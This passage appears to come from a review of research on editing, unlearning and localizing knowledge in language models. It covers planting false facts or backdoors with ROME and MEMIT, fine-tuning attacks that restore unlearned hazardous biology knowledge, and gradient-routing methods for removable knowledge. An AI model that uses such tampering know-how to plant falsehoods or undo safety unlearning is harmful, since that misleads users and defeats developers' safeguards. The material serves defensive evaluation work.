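A different test by Meng and colleagues gives better evidence for ROME. They inserted false statements into GPT-J and checked whether the edits damaged facts about similar subjects. Fine-tuning and ROME both made the model prefer the false answer almost every time. But after fine-tuning, the model preferred the right answer for only 10.3% of the similar subjects, compared with 78.9% after ROME and 83.0% before any edit. Fine-tuning with a cap on the change to each weight spared the similar subjects about as well as ROME, but it succeeded on only 47.9% of reworded questions,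 compared with 99.1% for ROME. ROME's advantage was therefore precision, which matters to anyone who wants a planted fact to go unnoticed.

Youssef and colleagues also report that other researchers have used editing to implant backdoors with as few as 15 examples, and that the backdoors survived later fine-tuning.

### How well edits work in newer models

Several later studies suggest that the success rates first reported were too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, edited the model to give the right answers, and asked the questions again under realistic conditions. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

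Much of the difference came from how researchers ran the tests. Earlier evaluations fed the model the correct answer token by token, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. They also ignored any output beyond the length of the expected answer. When Yang and colleagues let edited models finish naturally, the models often gave the right answer and then kept repeating it or added something false.

ROME did better than the average suggests. Its success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 98.7% under the old style of testing to 69.1% under the realistic one. The drop is a serious problem for a developer who needs thousands of reliable corrections, but less so for someone who wants to plant one falsehood and can check the result and try again. Rambling or repetitive answers would still make the tampering easier to notice.

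Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, questioned whether edited models learn the new fact at all. They tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it did the same when the prompt ended in "is not".

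On the dataset that contains this example, Llama edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. The problem was much smaller on another of the four datasets, where the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%. Language models can struggle with negation for other reasons, so the edit may not explain every failure. But the edited models also did badly when the team asked whether the new statement was true or false. Qwen edited with MEMIT gave the new answer directly in 93.4% of cases, but answered the true-or-false version correctly in only 37.3%.

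Liu and colleagues think that the edits link a name to an answer, largely regardless of the words between them. The mechanics of ROME and MEMIT make this plausible. Both methods take the key from the last token of the subject, and a language model processes text from left to right, so it has retrieved the new value before it reaches "is not". Such a shallow link may be enough to mislead users who ask directly about a planted false fact. Users who ask the same thing in several ways are more likely to notice the inconsistency.

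Edits seem to work even less well in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. It gave the desired answer 3% of the time before editing and 36% after a single ROME edit. AlphaEdit, a newer locate-and-edit method with stronger protection for existing knowledge, reached 43%. The edited model would often start with the new fact and then reason its way back to the old one.

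The ROME edit also reduced the model's score on unrelated questions from 15.5% to 3%, so it was not stealthy. With AlphaEdit the score fell only to 13.5%. *CRANE* (2026) describes related failures in reasoning models that handle images as well as text, and argues that researchers missed them because standard tests don't cover the reasoning. The largest model that Ren and colleagues edited had 14 billion weights, so their results may not apply to the biggest open-weight models.

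An edit also has to survive later changes to the model. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning erases edited facts much more readily than facts from pre-training. Freezing the edited layers helped preserve the edits, but someone who plants a fact can't make later users do this. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), full fine-tuning removes many more edits than LoRA does. A planted fact is therefore more likely to last if people use the model as it is or adapt it lightly. The backdoors that survived fine-tuning in Youssef and colleagues' account may be an exception, or they may have been tested less severely.

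### Objections and replies

There is good evidence for the objection that editing makes models unusable. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how repeated edits with ROME and MEMIT damage neighbouring facts and earlier edits until the model breaks down. Other researchers found that even a single ROME edit occasionally broke the model. Youssef and colleagues reply that corrected versions of ROME avoid the sudden collapses, and that most of the damage seems confined to locate-and-edit methods.

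Later evidence supports only part of this reply. Yang and colleagues tested a corrected version of ROME, but its success rate after 1,000 sequential edits was only 0.1% in all three models. MEND, which is not a locate-and-edit method, scored zero in the two models where the team could run it.

Tampering rarely needs a thousand edits. When Ren and colleagues tested their reasoning model on mathematics and other tasks, ten ROME edits lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.74 points. A hundred ROME edits brought it close to zero, although the same number of AlphaEdit edits caused little loss. This collapse in accuracy therefore limits mass editing much more than it limits planting a handful of false facts.

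Ren and colleagues also suggest why small edits add up to so much damage. A layer's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so the same change can be trivial in one direction and enormous in another. They measure the relative size of a change along a direction as

r = √n × |c| / σ

where c is the change that the edit causes along that direction and n is the number of inputs in the sample. σ, a singular value, is larger when activations vary more along the direction. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ is about 75 million times the smallest, so a change that is negligible along the strongest direction can swamp the normal signal along the weakest. In a sequence of ROME edits, success fell as r rose, with a rank correlation of −0.86. There was no significant link for AlphaEdit. The team presents the theory as a hypothesis that further experiments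 could refute.

Another objection is that few people use altered open models, because most rely on services such as ChatGPT, whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that their readers and customers see the output without knowing where it came from. They add that an employee could edit a closed model. Their answer explains how harm could spread beyond the people who download an altered model, but not how many people would download one. The thousands of models without safety training on Hugging Face show that people do use altered models. But those users usually want the alteration, while someone who hides a false fact needs people to trust the model.

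Youssef and colleagues argue that editing adds to the risk from the biases and misinformation in ordinary models, because edited falsehoods can be more targeted and more severe. Many detection methods look for systematic patterns, and a model with one planted falsehood may not show any. This is a good reason to worry about deliberate tampering, but they compare edited models only with untouched ones. Fine-tuning a model on carefully chosen false examples can also plant a narrow falsehood.

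### What localization contributes

People could implant backdoors by fine-tuning models on poisoned data long before they could edit model weights directly. Youssef and colleagues argue that editing avoids the high cost of fine-tuning a large generative model, but that advantage has shrunk now that cheap fine-tuning can undo some safety training. Measuring the uplift from an edit that uses 15 examples would also require comparing it with a fine-tuning attack that has the same examples and the same goal.

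Yang and colleagues compared ROME with FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, on ordinary facts. For single edits, ROME's advantage was modest and depended on the model. ROME succeeded on 69.1% of realistic questions in Llama 3 8B, against 56.0% for FT-M, but the two were almost equal in Mistral-7b, and FT-M led by 61.1% to 58.5% in Llama-2-7b-chat. After 1,000 edits in sequence, FT-M still succeeded 40.5% of the time on average, while ROME failed almost completely. By then, FT-M had heavily damaged unrelated knowledge.

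Even where ROME does better, a good deal of its advantage probably comes from its formula for changing the weights, which takes existing keys into account. Localization, the other part of a locate-and-edit method, may not be the reason. The fine-tuning that ROME beat on precision in GPT-J also changed only one layer, so ROME's advantage can't come simply from leaving the other layers alone.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Many facts in their data appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, yet edits inside that range could still change them. Editing five adjacent layers, to match the range that tracing had covered, didn't strengthen the link between tracing results and editing success. Tracing helped most in an artificial task where the model had to produce the right answer from a scrambled subject, but even there only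 slightly.

Hase and colleagues do credit causal tracing with helping to show where models generally retrieve facts, which is in early and middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. ROME works better at that token than at others. Because this pattern applies to many facts, an editor doesn't have to trace each one. Liu and colleagues, for example, took the layers to edit in both of their models from a public repository, and anyone who wants to plant a false fact can do the same.

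Localization has therefore already made editing easier for both benign and malicious users, but locating individual facts more precisely might not make it much easier. Hase and colleagues accept that if interpretability does improve editing further, it could also help people insert harmful beliefs or dangerous knowledge.

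## Restoring knowledge that unlearning left in the weights

ROME and MEMIT require the user to specify each fact to change. A developer who wants to remove a whole subject from a model, such as dangerous virology, can't list everything in it, so unlearning methods use sample texts about the subject. If these methods only suppress the knowledge, anyone with the weights may be able to restore it. How much a localization tool helps them depends on whether they need to know where the knowledge is stored.

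### How RMU works

One widely used method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published together with the WMDP test in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU fine-tunes the model on a forget set, such as papers on hazardous biology, and a retain set of ordinary Wikipedia text. Training reduces a loss with two terms:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the tokens in the forget set

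L_retain = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the tokens in the retain set

Here h_old and h_new are the activations at one chosen layer in the original model and in the model being changed. The double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences. The vector u is a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along that direction the target lies. α sets the weight given to the retain set.

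Suppose each activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A word in a virology paper gives the activation (3, 1), so its forget loss is 3² + 7² = 58. A word in an article about cricket used to give (2, 1) and now gives (2.1, 0.8), so its retain loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If α is 100, that drift adds 5 to the total loss. Training therefore pushes the virology activations towards (6, 8) and keeps the cricket activations almost unchanged.

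The direction u has no meaning. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that the effect came from the size of the activations. Later layers can't process unusually large activations properly, so the model no longer gives usable answers on the subject. RMU changes weights only in the MLP blocks of three neighbouring layers, which the team chose by trying different ones, without an attribution method.

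In Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 75.3% to 30.7% and on the cybersecurity part from 49.7% to 29.0%. Guessing would give 25% on either part. The score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The damage was mostly to neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions dropped from 57.2% to 22.3%, while college biology lost about five points.

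### What a low score leaves open

A model answers a WMDP question by scoring the letters A to D, and the highest-scoring letter counts as its answer. Accuracy near 25% means that the relevant knowledge no longer affects this choice. Unlearning could have caused this by deleting the knowledge or by suppressing it.

Li and colleagues knew about this problem and looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a layer's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. They also ran an automated search, on only two questions, for prompts that would extract an answer. The search got past the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

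Even so, they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered. They had designed RMU for companies that unlearn a closed model just before offering it to the public, so they treated recovery through fine-tuning as outside its purpose, though it is very relevant to open-weight models. But the experiment can't show whether the knowledge had survived unlearning, because the fine-tuning texts covered the same subject and could have taught it again.

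Multiple-choice accuracy is still a common measure of unlearning success. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its new unlearning method with RMU and measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP questions.

### Evidence of suppression inside the network

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used attribution to see what unlearning does to individual neurons. Their score for a neuron is

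A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer that the model should forget. This is input-times-gradient with zero as the second value. A positive score means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative score means that it makes the answer less likely.

Suppose two neurons each contribute +2 to an answer. Deleting the knowledge would reduce both contributions to 0. Unlearning could instead leave both unchanged and make a third neuron contribute −4. The total is 0 either way, but in the second case any later training that weakens the third neuron brings the answer back.

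The team made Llama 3.2 3B forget facts about celebrities and compared the scores before and after. With most of the existing methods they tried, negative contributions grew more than positive ones shrank. They examined one method, gradient difference, closely and found the suppression mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which earlier words the model draws on. This seems to cut the connection between a name and the facts about that person.

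The team also converted each layer's activations into a choice between the right answer and a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, several later layers favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time. A model with no knowledge of the facts would score 50%, so those layers must still have held information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Attribution scores are approximate, so the team also retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the rest rose from 0% to 52.6% after RMU and to 68.4% after gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the right answers less likely. The original model had scored 91.9%.

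Smaller recoveries in this experiment are weak evidence of recovered knowledge, because guessing could explain them. Each question has three options, and the team kept only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so a model that guessed afresh would score about 33%. Llama never scored above that level after retraining on unrelated instructions, but the team counts these cases as recovered knowledge.

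Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, studied image classifiers. They applied 12 unlearning methods to models that could recognise ten kinds of image, so that the models would forget one kind, such as birds. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They picked out the features that best identified birds and changed their values in the unlearned model:

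ĥ = h_unl + α (h_orig − h_unl)

Here h_orig and h_unl are a feature's values in the original and unlearned models, and α was 10. For eight of the 12 unlearning methods, this intervention at layer 10 raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% in both datasets. One of the eight was retraining on everything except the forgotten class, starting from a general pretrained model that had probably already learned features useful for recognising birds. Only a method that resets whole layers gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class at every layer tested.

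This is good evidence that later layers could still turn the right features into the label "bird". It is less clear that the unlearned model produced those features itself, because the missing values came from the original model. If a feature had survived unchanged, h_orig − h_unl would be zero and the intervention would do nothing. A failed restoration is also ambiguous, since resetting layers may have destroyed the route from the features to the label rather than the features themselves. Jang and colleagues caution that language models may behave differently and that sparse autoencoders can extract features even from untrained networks.

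Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, avoided the problem of identifying features by building a network small enough to trace completely. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. The team trained it to stop reporting one feature, B. The output for B is

max(0, score + b)

where b is a bias term. Suppose an input with B scores 0.6 and one without B scores 0.1. If b is −1, both outputs are 0 and the network seems to have forgotten B. If b is −0.3, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so B is visible again. But changing b can't help if the input without B had the higher score to begin with.

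In 100 of these networks, where B shared its direction in the compressed space with another feature, the team restored only this bias to its value from before suppression. The fraction of comparisons in which the output ranked an input with B above one without it rose from 0.505 to 0.815, where guessing gives 0.5. The repair was only partial, since at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected 35.5% of the inputs with B. Another repair, taking the absolute value of the score, also increased the output for B, but the output was even larger for inputs that contained only the other feature. A larger output is therefore not enough to show that knowledge has returned, and tests need to include inputs that should produce no response.

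The bias repair stopped working when the team also let the compressing part of the network change during suppression. The ranking measure was then 0.501 after the repair, and a linear probe found almost nothing. A more flexible classifier still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression, but adding a little random noise to the activations reduced it to chance. So the information was much weaker but still present. Samanta and colleagues stress that the repair needs a value from an earlier checkpoint, and they don't claim that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

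*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) does provide some direct evidence for language models. It reports that adding a suitable vector to a model's activations recovers unlearned knowledge across languages, which again suggests that unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

### How quickly fine-tuning undoes unlearning

Che, Casper and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved several versions from each, 65 models in total. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy, in per cent, for the best version from each method.

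| Method | What it does to the hazardous subject | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | nothing | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | makes the forget texts less likely | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | pushes activations in a random direction | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU + LAT | RMU with simulated attacks on activations | 32 | 39 | 64 |
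| RepNoise | makes activations resemble noise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | imitates a model that lacks the knowledge | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | turns activations at right angles to the old ones | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | projects activations to disrupt the subject | 31 | 32 | 64 |

The original model scored 70%, which is the natural limit for recovery. Tampering restored 31 of the 44 points that RMU had removed, and everything that ELM had removed. TAR, a tamper-resistant training method, resisted tampering much better, but its model could barely write fluent text.

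Several methods would have looked safe if tested only with prompts. The best prompt attack recovered only two points against representation rerouting, while tampering recovered 40. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo current unlearning methods within 16 steps. Their appendix also lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps, so some figures in the table may come from longer runs. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on those runs, because a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

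All of these models derive from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and others might behave differently. WMDP is also a multiple-choice test, so a model that recovers its score has not necessarily recovered the ability to help someone make a weapon. When the team used a separate test of biological capabilities from the UK AI Security Institute, most tampering results on WMDP were only weakly informative about scores on that test.

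### Restored or taught again

Fine-tuning can restore a capability either by uncovering knowledge that survived unlearning or by teaching that knowledge again. Only the first shows that the developer failed to remove the knowledge.

One way to separate the two is to test the model on knowledge that the fine-tuning data did not contain. Suppose the older brother from the homework example trains the model on a summary of the novel's first chapter. If the model then recounts the ending, it can't have learned it from the summary. Yang and colleagues tested this way by retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts and testing the rest. Guo and colleagues had earlier used the same approach with facts about athletes.

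The single-step result from Che and colleagues is convincing for a similar reason. That run used general biology papers chosen to leave out the hazardous topics, and one step on them is very unlikely to teach a model dangerous virology. The data may not even need to share a subject with the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless texts with similar sentence structure to the forgotten material restored more of it than texts on the same topic did.

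Another way is to measure relearning speed. If a model never trained on the novel needs 1,000 training steps to learn to recount its plot, and the unlearned model needs only 20, much of the plot was probably still in the weights. If both need about 1,000, the result is consistent with the plot having been deleted.

An unlearned model might relearn a novel quickly just because it was already trained on English and many other novels, so the ideal control has the same general knowledge and lacks only the target. *Lost but not erased* (2026) comes close to this comparison, using speech models that were trained on one language and then switched to another, like children adopted abroad. These models relearned the first language faster than models that had started with a different one. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with layers from a model never trained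 on that language, which suggests that those layers held the remaining traces of it.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* how relearning speed changes as fine-tuning continues. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with four levels of nested grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training.

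Separate processes seem to suppress the rules and erase their internal representations. Suppression took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Erasure took time proportional to 1/η², as expected if random noise in the updates gradually moves the weights away from their old values. Tripling the learning rate would therefore make suppression about three times faster and erasure about nine times faster. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values could prevent erasure altogether, even though the model still didn't produce the rules. A developer who protects other abilities by limiting how far unlearning changes the weights might therefore preserve the unwanted knowledge too.

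The team then took models from different points in the fine-tuning, retrained them on the full language, and compared them with a network trained from random weights. Models taken after suppression but before the representations were lost relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than the new network learned them. Models from the end of fine-tuning had lost most of this advantage and were faster only at the top level.

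Slow relearning is harder to interpret than fast relearning. Relearning time began to rise while the representations were still intact, because longer fine-tuning had made the missing rules less and less probable and retraining first had to reverse that. At the lowest level, the fine-tuned models were slower than the new network from every starting point. A developer who relied on speed alone could therefore mistake strong suppression for deletion. The comparison also comes from a single training run, and its control is less suitable than the one used for the speech models because a network with random weights has to learn the whole language.

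### What a location adds

Someone who wants to restore suppressed knowledge seems to gain little from a map of the weights. In Che and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning undid seven of the eight unlearning methods, and it didn't depend on knowing where the knowledge was or which weights unlearning had changed. Li and colleagues also restored performance without this information, as did *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

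Jang et al. and Samanta et al. restored a capability through a specific feature or bias. But they took the missing values from the model as it was before unlearning, and anyone who has that model already has the capability. Their experiments therefore make more sense as ways to examine a removal than to attack one. They suggest that a very small change can undo suppression, though neither team set out to compare the resources needed for such a repair with those needed for fine-tuning.

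Developers have more to gain. They can discover that a removal failed by fine-tuning the model themselves, so they don't strictly need attribution for that. What attribution adds is an explanation of the failure, and Yang and colleagues turned theirs into a better unlearning method. SSIUU takes an existing unlearning loss and adds a penalty whenever the attribution scores of neurons with a negative influence change from one training step to the next:

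total loss = unlearning loss + λ × change in the negative attribution scores

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because it becomes costly to create new suppression, training has to reduce the contributions that support the answer instead.

SSIUU adds a penalty to gradient difference, so comparing the two methods shows the penalty's effect. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten celebrity facts, Llama answered 48.1% of the other questions with gradient difference alone and 14.8% with SSIUU. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 27.8% and 4.8%. SSIUU also preserved more of the facts that the models were supposed to keep. On a second dataset, about invented authors, the score after retraining was 45.4 without the penalty and 31.8 with SSIUU. The SSIUU score had risen from 17.8 before retraining, so some of the knowledge had evidently survived unlearning.

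The benefit of attribution over other good methods is less certain. NPO, which doesn't use attribution, reached 18.3% on the Llama test, close to SSIUU's result. However, it did worse on Qwen and collapsed on the invented authors. Yang and colleagues worked only with facts about people in models of three billion weights, so they didn't test whether the penalty would make hazardous biology harder to restore. Boglioni and colleagues' planted-knowledge experiment gives some independent support, since targeting the true location reduced later leaks of email addresses.

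Even with better targeting, a developer must still find knowledge that may be spread across the whole network. Some researchers try to avoid this search by training a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a part they can remove. They compare their approach with RMU, an unlearning method.

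## Training models so that hazardous knowledge sits in removable parts

The simplest way to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model is data filtering, which deletes texts on dangerous topics before training begins. A filtered model has no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover, so researchers usually treat filtering as the standard that unlearning methods should meet.

But filtering needs accurate labels, and training sets are too large for people to label by hand. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous texts. Only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous, and using it means discarding more than 8% of the training data. Filtering also produces a single model with fixed knowledge, so a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has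 to train two models.

The alternative is to train on all the data and control which weights learn from the hazardous texts. The developer then knows where the hazardous knowledge is and doesn't need an attribution method to find it.

### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, changes this by multiplying the gradients by numbers that depend on the text. For a component v that feeds into components u, the rule is

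routed gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The developer sets α for each kind of text. If every α is 1, training works as usual. If α is 0 for a connection, no learning signal passes back through it. α affects only learning, so the model still uses all its weights to make predictions.

Suppose a model's prediction is a + b, where a is a general weight and b is a removable one. Both start at 0, the right answer for a virology text is 1, and each training step moves each weight it updates by half the remaining error. In ordinary training, both weights reach 0.5 after one step, so deleting b leaves half of the answer. If α is 0 for a, only b moves. It goes to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1 while a stays at 0, so deleting b removes the whole answer.

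The same example shows why routing can work even when some labels are wrong. Suppose the classifier overlooks another virology text, so the model trains on it in the ordinary way. By then a + b is close to 1, which leaves almost no error to correct, so a barely changes. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. With data filtering, an overlooked text would train the general weights on virology directly.

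In one case of absorption, researchers routed the learning signal for the word "California" to one position in a model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed any of them.

To remove knowledge, the researchers add new neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while routing the unwanted material to those neurons, and then delete the neurons. A little fine-tuning on harmless text repairs some of the damage. They first tried to remove knowledge of stories that mention trees or forests from a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, routing removed more than data filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering held up best under retraining,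 and routing was no better than RMU, the unlearning method from the previous section, after adjusting for the general damage routing had caused.

A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed just 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". After deletion, repair and retraining on two texts from WMDP's biology set, the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 0.182 higher on that set than before. It was only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text, so the removal was fairly selective. But retraining on two texts is a very mild attack, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the choice of words, layers and mask values.

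### Masking gradients throughout pretraining

SGTM, short for Selective Gradient Masking, is the version that Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. If that subject is biology, each text gets one of three treatments:

- **Labelled as biology:** the model uses all its weights to predict the text, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
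- **Confidently labelled as something else:** the reserved weights count as zero, so the rest of the model has to learn to manage without them.
- **Unlabelled or uncertain:** training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets some hazardous text change general weights. SGTM, a later method, computes all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones before updating the weights.

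The main test used a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. The reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, less than 2% of the model. For comparison, the team trained one model on Wikipedia without its biology articles (weak filtering) and another that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles (strict filtering).

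They then fine-tuned every weight of each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either SGTM or strict filtering. The Wikipedia data contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery after SGTM took two-thirds as much biology text as the whole dataset held, which suggests that the model was mostly learning the subject again rather than uncovering knowledge it still had.

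General damage could explain some of the slow recovery, because the SGTM model was also slightly worse at other subjects. To check, the team compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general performance was no better than SGTM's. SGTM's biology improved faster than that of the weakly filtered model at first, and then the two followed the same course. Some of the biology was therefore only superficially hidden, but most seems to have been missing.

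A model trained with SGTM had as much general knowledge as ordinary training would achieve with 5% less computing power. For medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the equivalent loss was 38%, compared with 7% for weak filtering and 67% for strict filtering. SGTM removed at least as much biology knowledge as strict filtering and did less harm to these neighbouring subjects.

Another experiment measured absorption directly. Researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine the Spanish to a reserved part of the model. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as ordinary training would have taught it from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This leakage was greater in smaller models, which is encouraging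 for larger ones, but the experiment covered only models with 8 million to 64 million weights.

These models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the evidence comes from how well they predict text. Wikipedia biology is also a mild stand-in for weapons knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that with SGTM, as with data filtering, a user can supply the missing information in the prompt.

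### One module for each subject

SGTM produces a full model and a cut one. GRAM, short for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, can produce many combinations from a single training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every MLP block for each sensitive subject. The block's output becomes

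output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the block's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

When the model trains on a virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only part of the time (half the time in the main experiments). On general text, the core always learns, and a random module is occasionally included so that the core can work with or without modules.

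Letting the core learn from sensitive text more often improves its general performance, but it also leaves the core with more of the knowledge the developer wants to remove. The team reports results as a compute ratio, where a score of 0.6 means that a model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a small model trained on children's stories, the score on general topics was 0.90 when the core never learned from the sensitive topics and 0.97 when it always did. The score on topics whose modules were off also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

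A more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Turning modules off gave results close to those of five models trained on separately filtered data, with a fifth of the training compute. The four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations. Virology performance was about the same with all four on as with the virology module alone.

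LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights from an earlier comparison, did about as well when the team trained one for each subject on top of a filtered model, but using several at once made performance worse. GRAM also coped better with missing labels. When only half of the data was labeled, a GRAM model with 400 million weights scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85 (lower is better).

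The team then tried to recover the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. On the children's stories, GRAM's score for removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and filtering's rose from 0.78 to 0.87. The score for MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model towards random guesses, rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a full recovery. The pattern was similar for the four realistic subjects.

These attacks used very little data. For the realistic subjects, the team had about 0.5 million tokens on the removed subject and could reuse them up to 200 times. SGTM's relearning test used 92 million tokens. Roland and colleagues say their budget represents a limited adversary, and they expect that more data or computing power would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

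The small budget also affects how to read their results on scale. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, they lost more of the removed subject, relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and recovered less of it. But the budget stayed the same while the training data grew, so the attack became relatively weaker. The budget was 1.3% of a subject's training text at 800 million weights and only about 0.2% at 5 billion. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues add that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

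Nobody yet knows how instruction training would affect the separation. Anthropic collaborated on the research but, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The company also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

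Developers can't apply SGTM or GRAM to a model they have already trained. They can instead freeze the model and route new learning into adapters, but this leaves the model's existing knowledge where it is. The 2026 paper *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies this method to unwanted behaviours in models with up to 32 billion weights.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents REX, a method that tries to move knowledge a model already has. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate blocks of neurons called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores every expert, and only the highest-scoring ones run. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models in the study, each of the 40 layers has 256 such experts and uses eight of them per token.

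REX has five stages:

1. **Copy the relevant experts.** REX counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text, and subtracts the second figure from the first. An expert with 32% and 30% is simply popular, while one with 9% and 1% seems to specialise in the hazardous subject. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences. It also scales down the originals to weaken what they know.
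2. **Separate the learning.** Hazardous text can change only the new experts. General text can change only the original ones, and the router can't use the new experts for it. The router itself learns from both.
3. **Steer the router.** Extra penalties push hazardous text towards the new experts and general text away from them.
4. **Cut and clean.** REX removes the new experts, then applies a light round of RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge that remains elsewhere.
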